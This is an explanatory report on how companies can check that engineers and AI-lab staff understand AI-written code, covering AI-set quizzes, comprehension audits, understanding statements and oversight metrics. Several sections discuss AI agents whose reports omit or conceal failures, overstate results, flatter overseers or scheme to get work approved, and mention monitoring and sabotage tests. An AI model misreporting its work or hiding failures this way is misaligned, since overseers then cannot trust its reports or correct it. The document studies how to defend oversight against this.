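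A colleague who wrote the quiz that comes next would have to decide what matters about the change, and might ask about something the explanation leaves out. If the AI writes the quiz, it will probably ask about what it has already explained. It may ask, for example, what happens when the shop sends a payment request twice, with "the bank ignores the second request" as the expected answer.

The AI can coach the engineer on the likely questions, so a correct answer may show only that she memorized it. If nobody supervises the quiz, she can have the AI answer for her.

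Finally, the AI can mark the answers. It would give full marks to the expected answer, which a human marker who knew the bank's rules would notice was wrong. It might even mark down an engineer who had checked the bank's documentation and written that the outcome depends on the reference number.

When one AI does all of this, the engineer's score measures how closely her answers agree with the AI's account of the code, so she can get a perfect score even if that account is wrong.

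Proctors can stop the AI from answering the quiz for the engineer, but they can't tell that it chose the wrong questions last week. She could take the quiz in a locked room with no phone, answer every question from her own understanding, and still pass while believing something false about the bank.

A marker can avoid this circularity by comparing her answers with the code instead of with the AI's explanation. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of developers who worked with coding agents, did this by checking what the developers said about the solution against the code they had submitted. It separately assessed whether they could give a coherent account of how they had worked, because someone can describe the process well and still be wrong about the result.

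### Quizzes that an AI writes about the code

An engineer can ask a coding assistant to quiz her on a change before she merges it, and a company could require her to pass. Anthropic's Claude Code already has Learning and Explanatory modes, and OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Study Mode, all intended to help users understand the material as well as finish the task. Researchers have also built Jask, which generates questions and answers about a learner's own Java code.

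The best information on how well AI-written quizzes work comes from the experiments, which needed questions about code that each participant had just finished. Martin-Lopez and colleagues considered interviewing everyone, but estimated that this would add four hours to their largest session, which had 24 people, even with two interviewers. Instead, they used a script that sent each person's code to o1, an OpenAI model, which wrote up to nine questions about it. Some questions asked where the code did a particular thing. Harder ones asked, for example, which faults would go unnoticed if someone removed a particular test.

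The researchers reviewed all 1,170 questions and threw out 120 as trivial or meaningless. For example, a comment in the code might give away the answer to anyone who searched for the right word. If bad questions occur at that rate and are spread at random, about 42% of unreviewed five-question quizzes will contain at least one. People also marked all the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well o1 would have marked them.

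Balepur and colleagues kept tighter control of the questions that tested reasoning. People designed 12 templates, such as one asking how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed, and an AI filled them in from each student's work. For the questions that tested recall, the researchers checked whether the wording gave away the answers. Two students who hadn't seen the code got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

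A quiz like this takes little effort and covers the exact change the engineer is about to approve, while faults are still easy to fix. It can reveal gaps in her understanding that she might not have noticed on her own, and knowing that a quiz is coming may persuade her to read the code in the first place. Such quizzes would plausibly help engineers catch more faults before they merge a change, but none of these experiments tested that.

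These benefits mostly come from using the quiz as practice. A bad practice question wastes a minute, and an engineer who notices a wrong answer has learned something useful about the AI. Using the same quiz as a condition for merging is riskier, because the company then has a record that someone understood the change, and other people may rely on that record without knowing who wrote the questions.

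### What a perfect score can hide

Suppose the payment change has ten behaviours that matter, including what the code does after a timeout, after a restart and when the bank declines a card. The AI's explanation covers eight of them but omits what happens if the order total changes between attempts and what happens if the customer cancels while a request is in progress.

An engineer who learns the explanation perfectly will score 100% on any quiz drawn from it. Now suppose that someone else draws five questions at random from all ten behaviours, with one question on each. There are 252 ways to choose five behaviours from ten, and 56 of them avoid both omissions:

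chance of asking about an omission = 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%

The chance depends on the number of questions and on how much the explanation leaves out.

| Questions drawn from the ten behaviours | Explanation omits one behaviour | Explanation omits two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 78% |
| 8 | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The company could still miss the problem. With five questions and two omissions, exactly one question concerns an omission 56% of the time, and two do 22% of the time. Suppose the engineer gets those questions wrong and all the others right. If the pass mark is four out of five, she fails only when both omissions come up. She therefore gets at least one question wrong 78% of the time but fails only 22% of the time, so a company that looks only at whether she passed would miss the problem in most of the cases where her answers reveal it. It would do better to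 look into every wrong answer and ask whether she forgot something or the explanation never mentioned it.

The example also assumes that somebody has a complete list of the ten behaviours. If the AI's explanation is the only list, nobody can write questions about the behaviours it leaves out. A person who makes a separate list may leave out the same two behaviours, because people may tend to overlook the same situations as an AI.

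### Why an AI's account may be incomplete

An AI's explanation can omit something because the AI made an honest mistake, because its training favoured explanations that people approve of, or because it is trying to deceive the engineer, who sees the same text in each case.

Honest omissions are inevitable because any explanation shorter than the code leaves something out. The AI may misjudge what matters, or may never have noticed the behaviour. Suppose a missing file stops the AI from doing part of its work, and its report doesn't mention this. The AI may have thought the file was unimportant, and might have reported the problem if its instructions had asked for anything that blocked the work.

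An overseer who learned from such a report could answer every question about what the model did without knowing that it never opened one of the files.

An AI's account of its work can also be wrong in the AI's favor. Suppose the AI tries to make the payment code faster, and its report overstates the improvement. One such error may be careless. But careless mistakes should make results look worse about as often as better, so if the AI's reports keep overstating its results, carelessness is probably not the whole explanation.

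Training could produce this without any intention to mislead. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and if the people giving it prefer confident, tidy explanations, training will reward such explanations, including some that are tidy because they leave out an awkward fact. Mitchell and colleagues cite several findings that make this plausible. Some chatbots side with users more often than other people would, and users prefer them to less agreeable chatbots and trust them more. In real conversations with Claude, some users drifted further from reality and still rated the conversations favourably. People who have to approve many agent requests in a row also stop paying close attention.

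Mitchell and colleagues worry that this could become a feedback loop, in which inattentive overseers approve poor work and their approval helps to train the next model. Their paper is a position paper, and much of this research concerns ordinary conversations, so applying it to explanations of code is an inference. If the inference is right, the explanations will tend to omit the facts most likely to make a reviewer object, such as a fault that the AI noticed and didn't fix.

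Deliberate deception would mean the AI withholds a fact to get its work approved. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, which found that leading models were capable of scheming, or pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. The researchers designed the tests to see whether scheming could happen, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday work. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research on agents whose reports concealed failures, or whose stated reasoning didn't match what had driven their actions. This is closer to the engineer's situation, but a report that conceals a failure doesn't prove intent, because training that rewards pleasing reports could also produce one.

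There is no publicly documented case of an AI deliberately helping its overseers pass a comprehension check to get its own work approved. AI systems do help people pass tests when asked, as one did for the KPMG partner, but this requires no aim beyond answering the user. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because few organisations require the overseers of an AI system to pass such a check, so there have been few opportunities. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose independent oral audits, know of no published scheme that makes a leading AI developer's work depend on its staff demonstrating their understanding. A case would also be hard to recognise, since an AI that steered engineers towards the easy questions would look like a helpful tutor.

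The engineer can ask the AI what its explanation left out, but the usefulness of the answer depends on the reason for the omission. If the omission was honest, she will often get a useful answer. If training has taught the AI to please her, it may mention the gap but play it down, and if it is trying to deceive her, it may say that nothing is missing. Asking the same AI therefore works best when the omission is least worrying. Questions based on the code and its requirements can expose the gap in all three cases.

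### When the AI's help is worth having

The AI can still be a good teacher. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the engineers who used AI to understand the material did about as well on the quiz as those who worked without AI, and the two who asked follow-up questions about the finished code did best. An AI can explain a particular line as many times as an engineer likes, at a level that suits her. If she has eight times as much code to approve as before, she may understand less if she refuses its help. She really understands what the AI taught her if she can later use it, without help, on questions that the AI didn't choose.

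The result may not fully apply to an AI that explains its own work. The engineers in that study were learning a documented public package, so the assistant's explanations were probably mostly right and the engineers could look things up. The payment code is new, and the shop may have no description of it except the AI's. If that description is wrong, an engineer can study hard with the AI, ask excellent questions and still misunderstand what the code does.

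A company can reduce this risk by having a different model set the questions, so that the AI that explains the code plays no part in choosing what the quiz covers. Balepur and colleagues did this, using GPT-5.2 to fill in questions about code that students had produced with GPT-4.1.

The material given to the second model matters at least as much. If the company gives it only the first model's explanation, it will write questions about the same eight behaviours, whereas with the code it might find the other two. It also needs the original request to notice that the code doesn't do something the shop asked for. Martin-Lopez and colleagues included the original request in their instructions to o1.

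The two models may also overlook the same things. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing any given behaviour. The chance that both miss it is:

chance both miss it = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is 0.2, and r is the correlation between the two models' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the models always miss the same things. Both models miss the behaviour 4% of the time when r is 0, 12% when r is 0.5, and 20% when r is 1, where the second model adds nothing. A second copy of the same model, like the one roon described, probably has an r closest to 1. A model from another company should do better, but the two may have learned from much of the same text.

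Both could miss a fact like the bank's rule about reference numbers, because nobody can work it out from the shop's code. The second model will write a question about that rule only if someone gives it the bank's documentation.

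## How could an AI developer check its staff's understanding without being misled?

The online shop has to check whether one engineer understands one change, while an AI developer has to make thousands of such checks. Developers already collect a lot of data about their AI agents, but little of it is about what their staff understand.

### What developers measure now

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing an agent's output for errors. Under their proposals, a company would survey researchers about how much time AI saves them, record how many hours they spend reviewing AI output, and count the faults that get past reviewers.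 It would also tell an AI to sabotage an experiment and check whether the monitoring caught the sabotage.

These metrics could reveal a problem without showing whether poor understanding caused it. Researchers who spend fewer hours on review may have become careless, or just faster. A rise in missed faults is better evidence that oversight is failing, but it appears only after the faults have got through. It is also one of the hardest to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts as a fault in complicated research.

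Two developers published their own figures in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and that agents needed human help at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who stepped in may have understood what went wrong, or may just have seen an error message and told the agent to try again. Researchers were also asking colleagues for technical help less often, and one team had stopped holding office hours. This saves time, but those conversations also gave colleagues a chance to notice that a researcher didn't understand their own experiment.

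Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarised the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Monitoring software blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions that month. Other software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and sent the 50 or so most serious to people.

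Bodkin and colleagues found that none of these published metrics tests whether staff understand the work. The figures could stay the same even if every approver at a company stopped understanding what they approved. Bodkin and colleagues also found that neither company had said what value of any metric would make it slow down.

### How much understanding is enough?

Lin and colleagues propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least a person in a particular job must understand for their oversight to be meaningful. Someone above the threshold can check more than whether an AI's output is plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when work should stop and go to someone else. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being unable to do another.

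An employer can write down what the overseer must understand, then test that understanding without AI. For software engineers, Lin and colleagues suggest diagnosing a planted bug, tracing the cause of a past incident, and explaining the reasons for an addition to the code before writing it. The employer should also describe in advance what failure would look like, such as an engineer who can fix a fault only by handing it back to the AI. Because these skills fade, the employer should repeat the tests periodically. If people fail, the employer can change how they work with the AI, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

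Lin and colleagues claim that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding falls below a critical threshold. They support this with an argument and a diagram but no data. They give no number for the threshold and say they left it abstract so that each field can define its own. AI may hide the loss of understanding during routine work, as they argue, but oversight could still weaken gradually. For example, engineers might catch 80% of serious faults one year, 70% the next and 60% the year after.

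An employer could look for a pass mark by testing many engineers without AI help, planting faults in their work, and plotting the share of faults they catch against their test scores. If the line bends sharply, the bend is a natural pass mark. If it slopes steadily, the employer has to decide how many missed faults it can tolerate. The result would hold only for that job and those kinds of fault, and the employer would have to repeat the study after adopting a model that makes subtler mistakes.

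### How a comprehension audit works

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. If those people didn't understand the research, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on it.

The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, experiments and plans. They would choose contributions to examine, some at random and others because they are important or because nobody seems to have looked at them closely. Bodkin and colleagues use "contribution" to mean a piece of work such as a new dataset, a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would have to answer for it, however much of it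 AI did.

The auditors prepare without telling the team. Once they are ready, they announce the audit and hold the meeting soon afterwards, so the team has little time to learn what it should already know. If the company doesn't hold the meeting in time, the work stops until it does.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails, and then follow up on the answers. Someone in the room must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no one person has to know everything.

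| Subject | Required depth |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, how the team worked | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| Why the trained model behaves as it does | No more than the field in general knows |

The last row is a sensible concession, since nobody can fully explain a large AI model. It also means a team can deserve to pass even if its model behaves dangerously for reasons nobody understands.

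The auditors can pass the team, pass it on condition that it fixes a less serious gap by a deadline, or fail it. One critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team has shown the auditors that it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw the releases affected. A team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team more time to study.

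Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built software that tries out many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, colleagues reviewed every change, and the code passed its automatic tests. The team's lead explains the design well, so an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early. The lead says that the software leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank above finished ones because of scores for tests that were never run. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

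In the other case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, runs the benchmark again and reports only the second set of scores. She admits that she can't justify leaving out the first. Her team passes because Bodkin and colleagues count this as an error of scientific judgement, and she understands the error when questioned. Another auditor could reasonably say that she didn't understand her own analysis. If a case written to clarify the grading is this debatable, auditors will probably disagree about real ones.

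### Signs that reviewers are paying less attention

Auditors could choose where to look by using records of code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change and comments on particular lines. Bodkin and colleagues analysed public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for other changes.

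Much of the fall is due to the size of the changes. The first two columns of figures are the study's monthly totals divided by the number of changes that a person reviewed.

| Reviewed changes | Lines per change | Comments per change | Comments per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

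Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, while AI-assisted changes were more than twice as long as changes in 2024. Reviewers may well be skimming, but the line counts include automatically generated files, so some of the extra lines may have needed no comment.

Comments are a poor measure of understanding. A reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to say, or correct a variable name without understanding the code. The study counts only human comments, and an AI reviewer may have already raised the obvious points. Some of the changes with no detected AI use probably involved AI, because many tools leave no trace. Staff at leading AI companies may behave differently from contributors to public projects.

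The share of changes reviewed by at least one other person hardly fell. It stayed near 80% where the researchers detected no AI use and was 71% for AI-assisted changes in June 2026, but this gap disappears when projects with more contributors count for more in the averages. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such figures can't show whether people understand the code, and would use them only to decide which teams to question.

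### How many audits would it take?

Random selection lets a company calculate its chance of finding a problem. Suppose that a share p of all contributions would fail an audit, and that auditors pick n of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of passing, so:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have just over a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). Bodkin and colleagues suggest doing 17 audits a quarter, which they consider modest.

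The formula holds only if the auditors recognise every failure. If AI assistance lets half of the failing teams pass, the failure rate the auditors can see drops from 25% to 12.5%. The company then has only a 90% chance of finding a failure with 17 audits, and needs 35 to get back to 99%. The table gives the number of audits needed for a 99% chance.

| True failure rate | Assistance hides none | Hides half | Hides four-fifths |
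|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 182 | 459 |
| 10% | 44 | 90 | 228 |
| 25% | 17 | 35 | 90 |

If AI assistance hides some failures, a company can compensate by running more audits, but the number needed soon becomes impractical, and no number is enough if assistance hides every failure. The company would usually do better to make each audit harder to fool.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 17 teams in a row pass, the visible failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. If assistance hides half the failures, the true rate could be as high as about 32%. These figures also assume that failures are independent. If one careless group accounts for most of them, auditors who question only a few groups may miss it.

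### Could AI help staff pass the audit?

Contributors may use AI during the meeting to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. That distinction is hard to maintain. In the fictional case about unfinished runs, the team could have asked an assistant to open the code that excludes those runs. A helpful assistant would have replied that no such code exists and explained what happens to the runs instead, which is what the auditor wanted to know. A plain text search on a screen everyone can see would be safer.

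Auditors can refuse credit for an answer if they see evidence that AI supplied it, but meeting in person, with no personal devices in the room, would do more to prevent staff from using AI.

The auditors may use AI to prepare, and probably have to if the contribution includes hundreds of agent runs. They must learn enough to lead the meeting and justify the grade themselves. This requirement rules out auditors who just read out an AI's questions, but not those who have learned an incomplete account from the AI and believe it. The auditors should therefore base their questions on the code, the logs and the original instructions, and use only another company's model for any AI help.

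Cramming is harder to deal with, because Bodkin and colleagues want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, which may have been weeks earlier. Contributors have to disclose anything they learned afterwards. The auditors also look for decision records and notes from the time, and count it against the team if expected records are missing. But an AI can write fluent decision records during the work without anyone on the team reading them. An engineer may also honestly forget a decision she understood in March, and look in May as if she never understood it.

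Logs of conversations with AI agents could help to distinguish staff who tried to understand the code during their work from those who crammed for the audit. Bodkin and colleagues already want auditors to check these logs for signs that staff question and inspect what agents produce. An engineer who asked the agent in March why it had filled in the missing scores was probably trying to understand the code, while one who first asked the evening before the audit was probably cramming. Staff could keep their cramming out of the logs by using a personal account, though company rules would probably forbid them to put confidential code into one.

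Whether cramming matters depends on what the company wants to know. An engineer who learned the system last night is still useful if the company needs someone to fix it tomorrow. But if she didn't understand what she approved last month, her answers could hide that.

### A statement from the person who decides

A comprehension audit tests a team after it has done the work. The Personal Understanding Statement, which Barrett and colleagues described in August 2026, is for someone about to make a decision, such as an executive approving a new model for release. The executive claims to understand enough to decide, and supports that claim for each of four things:

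- the argument that the system is safe
- the system and its surroundings
- the decision and its consequences
- the reasons for considering this decision instead of another one

The last of these is easy to overlook. An executive could thoroughly understand the case for releasing a model to everyone without ever having considered releasing it to a few customers first.

For all four, the executive must show the five abilities, from reasoning to revising, that Barrett and colleagues use to define understanding. The statement marks each part as understood directly or taken on trust. Executives must still know what role each part taken on trust plays and say why they trust the people who produced it.

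The statement also includes a record of what the person doesn't understand. For the engineer approving the payment code, it might look like this.

| Item | Her understanding | Does approval depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the code formats its log messages | Knows only what it is for | No | Records the gap |
| How the bank treats repeated requests | Partial | Yes | Reads the bank's rules before approving |
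| How the fraud checker scores an order | Knows only what it is for | Yes | Relies on the fraud team and records why |

An AI could write a convincing statement for an executive, including a modest list of gaps, so the statement is weak evidence of understanding without the accompanying tests, such as defending the safety case unaided and challenging a flawed AI argument. For example, the AI might argue that a company's agents are safe because monitoring blocked only 0.002% of their actions. The executive should object that this figure counts only the actions that the monitoring software recognised as dangerous.

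People can list only the gaps they know about. Barrett and colleagues try to uncover others by having the decision-maker apply a fixed set of prompt words to every claim in the safety case and investigate any feeling of unease. This may expose a vague assumption, but it is less likely to expose a mistake that someone is confident about, because an engineer who has learned a tidy but false account of the bank's rules has no reason to feel uneasy.

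Four people spent 12 weeks playing roles in the robotics company case. Writing the statements made them admit to gaps, even though they had worked on the safety case. But the tests haven't been tried, so nobody knows whether they would catch a decision-maker who doesn't understand. Barrett and colleagues also leave open what would entitle someone to trust a whole chain of people. For example, a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

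### Objections

Nobody has piloted a comprehension audit either. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours of their time, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. The estimate excludes training the auditors and giving them access. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would take roughly eight full-time auditors one quarter. A leading AI developer could easily afford that, but the delay after a failure would probably cost it much more.

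The pilot would have no power to stop releases. One of its targets is for two auditors, grading separately, to agree on at least 90% of their topic ratings, which they could reach by chance. If each auditor passed 95% of topics but chose at random which ones, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed the problems.

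Finding auditors may be harder than paying them, because auditors need roughly the same expertise as the researchers they question. They also have few leading developers to work for, so upsetting one may lose them much of their market. Bodkin and colleagues would like regulators to require the audits eventually, and they think this safeguard is strongest when the company can't choose its own auditor.

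Even an outside evaluator with extensive access may be unable to publish its evidence. METR, a research group that assesses AI risks, had such access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. If an audit of staff understanding were redacted in the same way, readers would learn the grade but might have to trust the auditors about the reasons for it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

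Competition gives companies a reason to weaken the audits, especially since a failed audit could delay a release while a rival goes ahead. Bodkin and colleagues propose that companies write the consequences of failure into their safety policies in advance, but they leave enforcement to the company's research and engineering leaders, who may be the people most eager to release. Staff feel the same pressure, and Lin and colleagues argue that when an employer rewards speed above all, it is rational to treat every check as a formality.

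Developers do sometimes stop work. In July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after a security incident involving its agents. When it later restricted work on one class of models, other projects used about 85% of the freed computing power. A pause after a failed audit may therefore disrupt companies less than they fear, though it would also do less to slow them down. But OpenAI was responding to a serious incident, and it would take more discipline to stop because an engineer gave a poor answer in a meeting.

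The audits could also turn engineers into scapegoats for a pace of work their managers chose. Bodkin and colleagues hold the team collectively responsible and forbid the company to punish anyone or mark them down for failing. This should make people more willing to admit ignorance, although their coworkers will still know whose answer delayed the release. Lin and colleagues add that people should be responsible only for what they can check. If a company gives an engineer more code than anyone could understand, the managers who set that workload should answer for the result.

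The most basic objection is that human understanding may no longer be necessary. A second AI can review code faster than a person, and may soon catch more faults. Lin and colleagues reply that a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to practise on, which leaves them less prepared for a rare and serious one. This is a good reason to run drills, but it assumes that a person will be the best help available when that failure comes. Bodkin and colleagues argue that nobody has shown AI review to be an adequate substitute, so companies should keep people who understand the work until someone does. This burden of proof is reasonable while models still sometimes hide their failures. No study has yet tested whether teams that could pass such an audit let fewer dangerous faults through than teams that couldn't.
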